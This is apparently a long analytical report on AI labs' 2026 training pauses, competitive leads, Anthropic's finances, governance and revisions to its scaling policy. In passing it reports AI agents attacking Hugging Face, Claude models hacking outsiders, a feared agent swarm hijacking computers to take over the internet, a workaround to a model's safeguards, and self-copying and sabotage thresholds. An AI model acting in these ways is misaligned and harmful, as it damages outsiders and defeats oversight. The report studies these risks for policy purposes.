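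Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first, so the wider pause must have been a little shorter. It lasted at least six days, because OpenAI had announced it by 25 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company now bars internet access when it trains frontier models.

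OpenAI did not visibly lose its place. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within about a month of the end of the first pause. But that model must have been well advanced before the pause began, so any lost time would show up in a later model. The two pauses also total less than four weeks, which is short enough to be indistinguishable from normal variation in training schedules.

Competitors kept working during the pauses. Z.ai announced and released GLM-5.3 in the weeks around the first one, and Anthropic released two models in September, the month of the second. These launches show how much can happen in the field while one developer pauses. They are not evidence that rivals exploit restraint, because neither company could have planned its launches in response to a pause it had learned of only days or weeks earlier.

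OpenAI's restart also illustrates a problem that Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress describes. The company resumed training three weeks before announcing the restart on 23 October. A competitor that had slowed down in September to match OpenAI could have gone on waiting while OpenAI trained. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and no competitor is known to have slowed down for this reason. But companies cannot match each other's pauses if they learn weeks late that one has ended.

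Another reason the pauses are weak evidence about caution is that a company whose agents have attacked outsiders has legal, political and commercial reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. The pauses show that a frontier developer can halt its most important work for a week or two and survive, but they give little indication of whether it would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

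### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's later start

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

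Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the response a rare moment of agreement among competing labs. The agreement did not slow development at first. Anthropic's new commitment in September was to let in embedded evaluators, and its own development was speeding up. On 5 November the Associated Press reported that METR, having examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from help from AI.

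Amodei then announced in his second essay, on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The company wanted the time to improve its alignment work and better protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

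Anthropic's delay is a better test than OpenAI's pauses because Anthropic chose it when it had no accident of its own to explain that month. But the delay covers only the pretraining of one model, and the rest of the company's research and development continues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Customers keep the existing models, which Anthropic can go on improving with further training. It can also use the chips that pretraining would have needed for other work.

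*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. This less noticed part of the announcement may set Anthropic back as much as the delay itself. If the employees stay on those projects after January, the model may advance more slowly once training has begun. If the six-week delay makes training go more smoothly, Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

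If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates, a year that included a complete six-week stop would still contain as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay therefore comes nowhere near undoing the acceleration. But it sets Anthropic back more than it would have before, since six weeks now contain the progress that used to take twelve.

Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait is voluntary and narrower than the compulsory one that annawang proposed.

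The wait probably slows Anthropic only a little. A company that finished such a model every five weeks, about the rate at which Anthropic released its three autumn models, would keep its capability researchers from using the newest one for two weeks in every five, but they could still use the previous one. Amodei suggests that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next, which is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much more cautious he thinks a developer can be when its competitors have to wait too.

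OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and propose a starting point for shared safety standards. A shared standard could eventually slow every developer, but it is not the same as matching Anthropic's six weeks. Altman and Brockman also praise competition because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

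METR found that the time horizons of frontier models double about every 3.6 months. The last column compares the delays of 2026 by showing how far the field would advance during each one at that rate.

| Delay | Length | What stopped | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models, February to June | About 4 months | General release | 116% |
| OpenAI, from late July | 2 weeks | Frontier training | 9% |
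| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of top models | 7% |
| Anthropic's next model, November to January | At least 6 weeks | Start of pretraining | 30% or more |
| Anthropic's new internal rule | 14 days per model | Use in capabilities research | 9% |

The delays that stopped research were all short, and research was free to continue during the longest one. Plan C would require a responsible leader to stop its most important research for several months. No frontier developer has yet done that, so none of these cases tests the plan.

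### How long leads are now

A six-week delay matters more when the lead is short. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in making Anthropic's sacrifice look large, but other measures show similar or shorter leads.

| Measure | Period or date | Size of the lead |
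|---|---|---|
| Median time a model kept first place on Epoch AI's index | Since February 2024 | About 7 weeks |
| Best closed models over best open-weight models, Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| American over Chinese models, Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Mythos-class models over GLM-5.3, in building exploits | February to August 2026 | About 6 months |
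| Between American companies, Amodei's estimate | 30 November 2026 | Rarely more than a few months |
| American over Chinese models, Amodei's estimate | 30 November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

A six-week delay would use up about 85 percent of a seven-week lead and about 20 percent of a seven-month one. Anthropic can therefore fall behind an American rival through this delay alone, but it is unlikely to fall behind a Chinese developer unless it extends the delay several times. Amodei calls six weeks a serious concession, but he also argues, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. The difference between the two leads helps explain how he can hold both views.

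These measures have different limitations. Epoch AI's index leaves out unreleased models. The comparison with GLM-5.3 covers a single ability, which Z.ai may have concentrated on. Amodei knows what his own company has in private but presumably has to guess about other companies. The four-month average for open-weight models is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models partly because it covers a more recent period, and the gap may have narrowed since 2023.

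Anthropic was still at or near the front at the start of December 2026, half a year after it ended its four-month wait to release Mythos. Lotz, writing on 30 November, described it as at the forefront of development, and it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. This counts against the view that any serious delay ends a developer's time at the frontier. It is weaker evidence about delays in training, because Anthropic's researchers had Mythos throughout the wait.

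Anthropic might be further ahead if it had released Mythos in February 2026, because it would have had four more months of sales and more money for chips. But an earlier release might also have led to a disaster with a customer, provoked the government sooner, or given competitors a model to learn from while Anthropic was still far ahead. Nobody can test which would have happened. Anthropic did stay in front, but it may have been able to wait only because its lead was unusually long. If so, a company with a rival seven weeks behind could not do the same.

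Mowshowitz objects to counting that lead as a success. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to influence its rivals, and that this draws them into racing for both safety and superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is still far too low, which makes this a bad trade, especially as Amodei admits that a company can influence others from second place. On this view, the Mythos delay offset some of the acceleration that Anthropic's own progress had caused.

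The pretraining delay will be harder to judge than the wait for Mythos, which ran from a finished model to its public release. A model that starts pretraining in January will not reach customers for months, and Anthropic has not shown what it would have released on the earlier schedule. Outsiders cannot see its competitors' unreleased models either, and OpenAI has been training its next systems again since 1 October. The first clear sign of a lost lead will come in 2027, if Anthropic's next model arrives late and a rival has already released an equally capable one.

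## Revenue, investors and government pressure

A developer that holds back a model loses time and sales, and it needs the revenue to buy chips for training its next models. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and the documents it had to file beforehand give some idea of how long it could afford to delay a release.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must usually file a registration statement, or S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so an S-1 is better evidence of a company's position than an essay by its chief executive. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

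Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth had slowed. Revenue grew 144 percent between the first and second quarters and 47 percent between the second and third. An operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

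The filing attributes the operating loss mainly to two expenses. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than contracts signed years ahead, and it recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Neither expense was a safety measure, and the short-term contracts seem to result more from fast growth than from caution. The quarter's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of the underlying business. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that an accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost over nine months.

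Anthropic's accounts do not show the sales it would have made by releasing Mythos in February. But its revenue grew twelvefold in a year that included the four-month wait, so caution on that scale did not leave the company short of money.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover risks. The most unusual warning, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), is that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The November amendment discloses that Anthropic may soon meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo says meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules, which might slow the company down.

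Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable danger, because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). By his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But Amodei wants limits on how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic can follow the plan and respect such limits only if its rivals slow down too.

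Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace its development on its own, apart from letting in embedded evaluators. A month later, Amodei announced a six-week training delay, which went somewhat further.

### Bills that do not wait

Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases over roughly two decades, almost all of it for computing. The total includes about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud service and excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

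Long contracts give a developer cheaper computing power and a guaranteed supply, but they fix its costs. If it delays a model, its income falls or grows more slowly while its bills stay the same. AP reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months. At the third quarter's rate, the company's revenue over the same period would be about $68 billion, not quite enough to cover those payments, let alone salaries and other expenses. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing or draw on its investors' money.

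Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion in October, and the share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A small part of the proceeds went to existing shareholders, but that still leaves Anthropic with more than $200 billion. The table compares that sum with the payments due during delays of different lengths, assuming the $70 billion is spread evenly over the year.

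| Length of delay | Payments due meanwhile | Share of $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $2.7 billion | 1% |
| Six weeks | $8.1 billion | 4% |
| Four months | $23 billion | 12% |
| One year | $70 billion | 35% |

The danger is smaller than these figures suggest, because customers would keep paying for existing models during a delay. If revenue stayed flat for one quarter instead of growing by another 47 percent, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in revenue. It could also use idle training chips to serve customers, or rent them out if its contracts allow. Anthropic itself paid a high price for short-term computing, which suggests that it would find renters.

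The commitments do not make a delay of weeks or a few months unaffordable, but they make it hard to slow down for the extra year or two that Amodei would like. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover the $895.4 billion. A slowdown that bound every developer would protect Anthropic's market share, but its payments would still be due on a schedule that assumes rapid growth. A developer that commits more money to stay in front therefore becomes more dependent on the progress it may later want to slow.

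### Who can protect a decision to wait

General Motors stopped funding Cruise when expansion looked too expensive. Anthropic's founders have tried to prevent public shareholders from forcing a similar decision on them.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This protects directors legally if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but it does not require them to delay it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so other people harmed by a reckless release could not sue on this basis.

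The founders' votes are a stronger defence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single special share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and cannot be diluted by new stock. Public investors split the remaining 49.9 percent, so they cannot outvote the founders or take over the company against their wishes. The Information had earlier reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, citing two people familiar with the plan, that its aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

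That protection weakens if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the special share, because its votes then follow those of the public shareholders. A costly pause might divide them, and the dispute could give investors more say in whether to pause. The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. In principle they could appoint directors who would slow the company down when its founders would not. Their power has several limits:

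- The S-1 denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.
- The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.
- The agreement that governs the trust is not public, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

loops also describes how the board stood in early October 2026, before the share sale. The trust could choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Amodei and the other two could therefore have outvoted all of the trust's directors.

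The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well placed to resist commercial pressure, but they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

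This structure protects the founders whether they wait or race, but it cannot stop customers from leaving or suppliers from demanding payment. The founders also have a personal interest in the share price. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the end of the first day's trading, although all have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings.

Anthropic's shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. A company can evidently raise money while telling investors that they will have little control and that its mission may limit its profits. But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and investors may not have expected the mission to interfere. Amodei announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after trading began.

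### Two lists of evidence about one company

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked in October 2026 what kind of company Anthropic was. He was responding to its handling of the leak of its draft AI bill. Calvin gave nine examples that suggested it was an ordinary company in a race, and Amodei answered with nine choices that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. The first table draws on Mowshowitz's account of the exchange.

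| Calvin's example | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team to design chips | Ordinary business that predates his call for pacing |
| Computing deals worth $500 billion | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks | The same |
| Huge internal spending of computing power on faster AI research | The same |
| A revised scaling policy that drops unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
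| A weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, later walked back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The leaked draft bill | Anthropic could have handled it better |

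Amodei conceded the examples about what Anthropic said to politicians and the public, but none involving chips, computing power or binding rules, which matter more to the speed of the race. Calling the first four examples ordinary business does little to answer Calvin's complaint that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary racing company. Amodei's better answer is that many of the examples follow from a strategy Anthropic has held for years, which is to influence the industry from the frontier, and staying there requires chips.

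His own list deserves the same scrutiny. A sacrifice is good evidence of a company's values only if a company interested solely in profit would have refused to make it. For each choice, the second table lists what the company mainly gave up and one way the choice might also have helped its business.

| Amodei's example | Main cost | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53, California's AI safety law | Political goodwill | Rivals must also follow the law |
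| Strict safeguards against biological misuse | Customers whose legitimate work they block | Less risk of a disaster involving Claude |
| Delaying Mythos | Up to four months of sales | Publicity, and more time to prepare |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay | Political goodwill | Influence over future rules |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A customer, and a long legal fight | Support from staff and consumers |
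| Supporting export controls | Goodwill among companies that sell to China | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Revenue | Fewer chances for rivals to learn from Claude |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, and material for critics | Trust among business customers |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a Public Benefit Fund | About $82 billion at the first day's closing price | Reputation |

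The biological safeguards look like one of Anthropic's clearest sacrifices. According to Constantin, Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. A company interested only in sales would probably have loosened them. Delaying Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms also required large, predictable sacrifices. The essay and the reports required much smaller ones, and the position on export controls fits Anthropic's commercial interests, so we can learn little from it.

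The gift of stock is by far the largest item in dollars, but it hardly affects the race because it reduces the other shareholders' stakes without taking chips, staff or time from the company.

Mowshowitz does not think any of the nine choices was a "nefarious scheme". Overall, he thinks a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires. He thinks Anthropic could succeed with better operations if safety mainly takes competent people who care about it, but that things look grim for everyone if the technical problem is much harder than that. The two lists cannot settle the disagreement over how hard the problem is.

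### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic was supplying Claude to the US military but wanted assurances that it would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

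Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said the agreement included similar limits. Whether or not those limits were effective, a competitor was ready to replace Anthropic.

The lost contract was fairly small, worth up to $200 million, or about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The designation could do more damage by frightening other customers. Nolan reports that the S-1 warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection.

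In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for its speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the designation was still in force in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

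The appeals court's reasoning could put other careful developers at a disadvantage. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer needs some of that ability to correct a dangerous model or block misuse after a sale. If other agencies adopt the same reasoning, they could prefer suppliers that give up control over their models.

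The refusal drove some people away, but it clearly attracted some consumers. At the end of February, as news of the dispute spread, Claude's phone app rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store. Publicity must have helped, and many people who download a free app never pay for it. Nobody has shown that the new users made up for the customers Anthropic lost or might still lose.

### The order to withdraw two models

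The government next intervened over the power of Anthropic's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by Thompson (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, that complying meant disabling both models for all customers.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, known flaws. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround. White House officials suggested that the company's leaders had not taken legitimate security concerns seriously enough. The problem apparently came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for many customers.

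The government objected that the protections on models Anthropic had released had failed, so this was not simply a punishment for caution. But the company's earlier warnings probably made matters worse. In April it had said that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and in June it began selling a version with safeguards. Any flaw in those safeguards then looked more alarming than it would have if the company had said little about the danger.

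The episode did no obvious financial damage. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, which included most of the withdrawal, but not in the first or third. Both models had been on sale only briefly, though, so the accounts cannot show how much they would have earned.

Government action can also help a careful developer. OpenAI had to limit its release of GPT-5.6 that summer for similar reasons, so Anthropic was not the only company held back. Amodei wants legislation that restrains every sufficiently powerful model, which would reduce the disadvantage of waiting. Companies can also plan around a known waiting period more easily than around an order that takes effect the same evening. The Pentagon dispute, however, hurt the more cautious company, because Anthropic lost a customer by setting limits and a competitor gained one.

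### Does safety sell?

Many critics see Anthropic's warnings as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. Thompson, a technology analyst, has some sympathy for this view, but he finds Fable very impressive and accepts that its cautious rollout may have been justified. He argues that Anthropic's unusual strength is its belief in its own commitment to safety, which gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government.

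Thompson starts from the risk that AI models become commodities, because developers spend billions on a leading model and free models from China and elsewhere soon come close to it. A developer that wants lasting profits then has a strong reason to control the product through which people use AI. Other companies would pursue that position for money, while Anthropic's staff can pursue it in the belief that the world is safer if Anthropic wins.

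This belief could help a cautious leader stay in front by attracting talented people and making them work harder, as Karnofsky hopes. It could also make the leader less cautious, because if staying ahead serves safety, almost any competitive move can look like a safety measure.

The financial results give only modest support to the idea that customers pay for safety. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million in a year, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Large companies value a supplier they can trust with their data and systems, but Claude is also very capable, and the accounts don't show how much each of these attracted customers.

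The third quarter suggests that capability matters more to customers than a reputation for safety. Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, down from $6.8 billion in the quarter before. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in those months. People disliked several of its Opus models, Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year. Anthropic's reputation for safety had not obviously got worse, so if customers bought mainly on reputation, weaker models should have mattered less.

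Success may also have changed Anthropic. In 2022 it kept Claude off the market because it did not want to speed up the race. By October 2026 it was telling investors that its future depended on AI that improves AI, in a document that Mowshowitz thinks was written to sound as much as possible like a normal company's. Amodei would reply that leading from the frontier was always the strategy, and Anthropic has kept making expensive choices as it has grown. Both accounts can be true, because a growing company can give up more money while giving up a smaller share of what it has.

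Anthropic's decision in January 2027 on whether to extend its training delay will show how much financial pressure it is willing to accept. If it does extend the delay, an average of about $190 million in commitments will fall due each day of the extension.

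## Written safety commitments and their revision

Anthropic will decide in January 2027 whether to extend the six-week delay to its next frontier model. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, leaves that decision to the company. The versions in force before February 2026 appeared to commit Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, which would have left it much less choice.

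### The promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. A model that reached a given capability level required the matching safeguards. If Anthropic could not put them in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always included an exception to its restrictions. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew in their analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Version 1.0 of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another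 developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's policy contained a competitor clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Sixteen months before Anthropic dropped its promise, a careless rival could therefore already release the company from it. But the clause was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

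Anthropic changed other requirements along the way, in both directions.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three; signs that a model could copy itself and survive alone now led to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | A new threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes |
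| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |

The last change matters most for judging the policy, because Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. That may be right, but the company narrowed a requirement just as it was about to take effect, which is what critics of voluntary promises expect.

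### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several earlier requirements moved to the second group.

| Before version 3.0 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards cannot keep risk acceptable | Explain in public why the benefits justify the risk |
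| Protect the most capable models from theft by states | A recommendation to the industry, plus research projects on security |
| Show that misalignment risk is acceptable once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation to the industry, at a higher level of capability |
| Set out the safeguards for two levels ahead | Publish a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain at least ASL-3 protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

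The roadmap lists goals, with target dates, for security, alignment, public policy and preventing misuse. Anthropic grades its own progress and states that the goals are not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, the company must estimate the overall danger and explain why it is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

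Outside review of these reports is required only when the model is "highly capable", a demanding threshold, and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, and now promises to show it to at least 200 employees.

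Anthropic's old policy would have stopped the company in some circumstances, while the new one requires it to explain why it is carrying on. A frank explanation can help governments and journalists apply pressure. But Anthropic could publish a report concluding that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, deploy its next model, and still comply with the new policy.

### When Anthropic is ahead, and when it is not

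Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains what remains of the promise to wait. The first three rows below summarise the appendix, and the last row follows from what it leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
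| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay as needed |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one has weak safeguards | No delay |

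The promise in the first row resembles Plan C, in which a responsible company uses its lead to work on safety. It also protects Anthropic from being overtaken, because the company no longer has to wait once its lead is gone. Anthropic can therefore keep this promise and stay near the front, though it would give up its lead.

The last row looks most like today's industry. Leads among American companies are short, and the first promise would apply only if Anthropic had "clear evidence" that none of them would "soon" catch up. The policy defines neither "soon" nor "significant lead". Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing if it were in a close race with one careless competitor. That wording is newer than version 3.0. In April, after readers asked for clarification, the company added a passage on its freedom to pause.

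### A threshold that keeps moving

The first two promises apply only once a model is highly capable, and Anthropic has repeatedly changed what that means.

Before February 2026, the nearest threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming hard and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

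In April Anthropic specified that AI's capabilities had to advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure of computing power and efficiency, a year at double speed would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Version 3.4 offers two ways to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
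- AI progress has doubled, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be a large part of the reason, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

Steady or slowing progress does not meet the second test, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define.

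By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration does not settle whether it meets that definition, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and uses a different baseline. If Anthropic does meet it, heavily redacted reports must have outside review, and the first two promises in Appendix A can apply. Anthropic would still have no duty to delay while a careless rival was close behind.

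Some revisions are harder to classify as looser or stricter. In May, Anthropic extended its threshold for novel biological weapons to include those about as destructive as COVID-19. Version 3.0 had covered only far more destructive weapons. But an AI now meets the threshold only if it can replace a world-leading specialist, whereas before it was enough to give a team significant help.

All of these changes may have been sensible, but a company that redefines a threshold while approaching it has a lot of control over when its promises start to apply.

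### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives for version 3.0 is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time he saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

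Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old version when it announced the new one. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear signal that persuaded governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, stronger models were available. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

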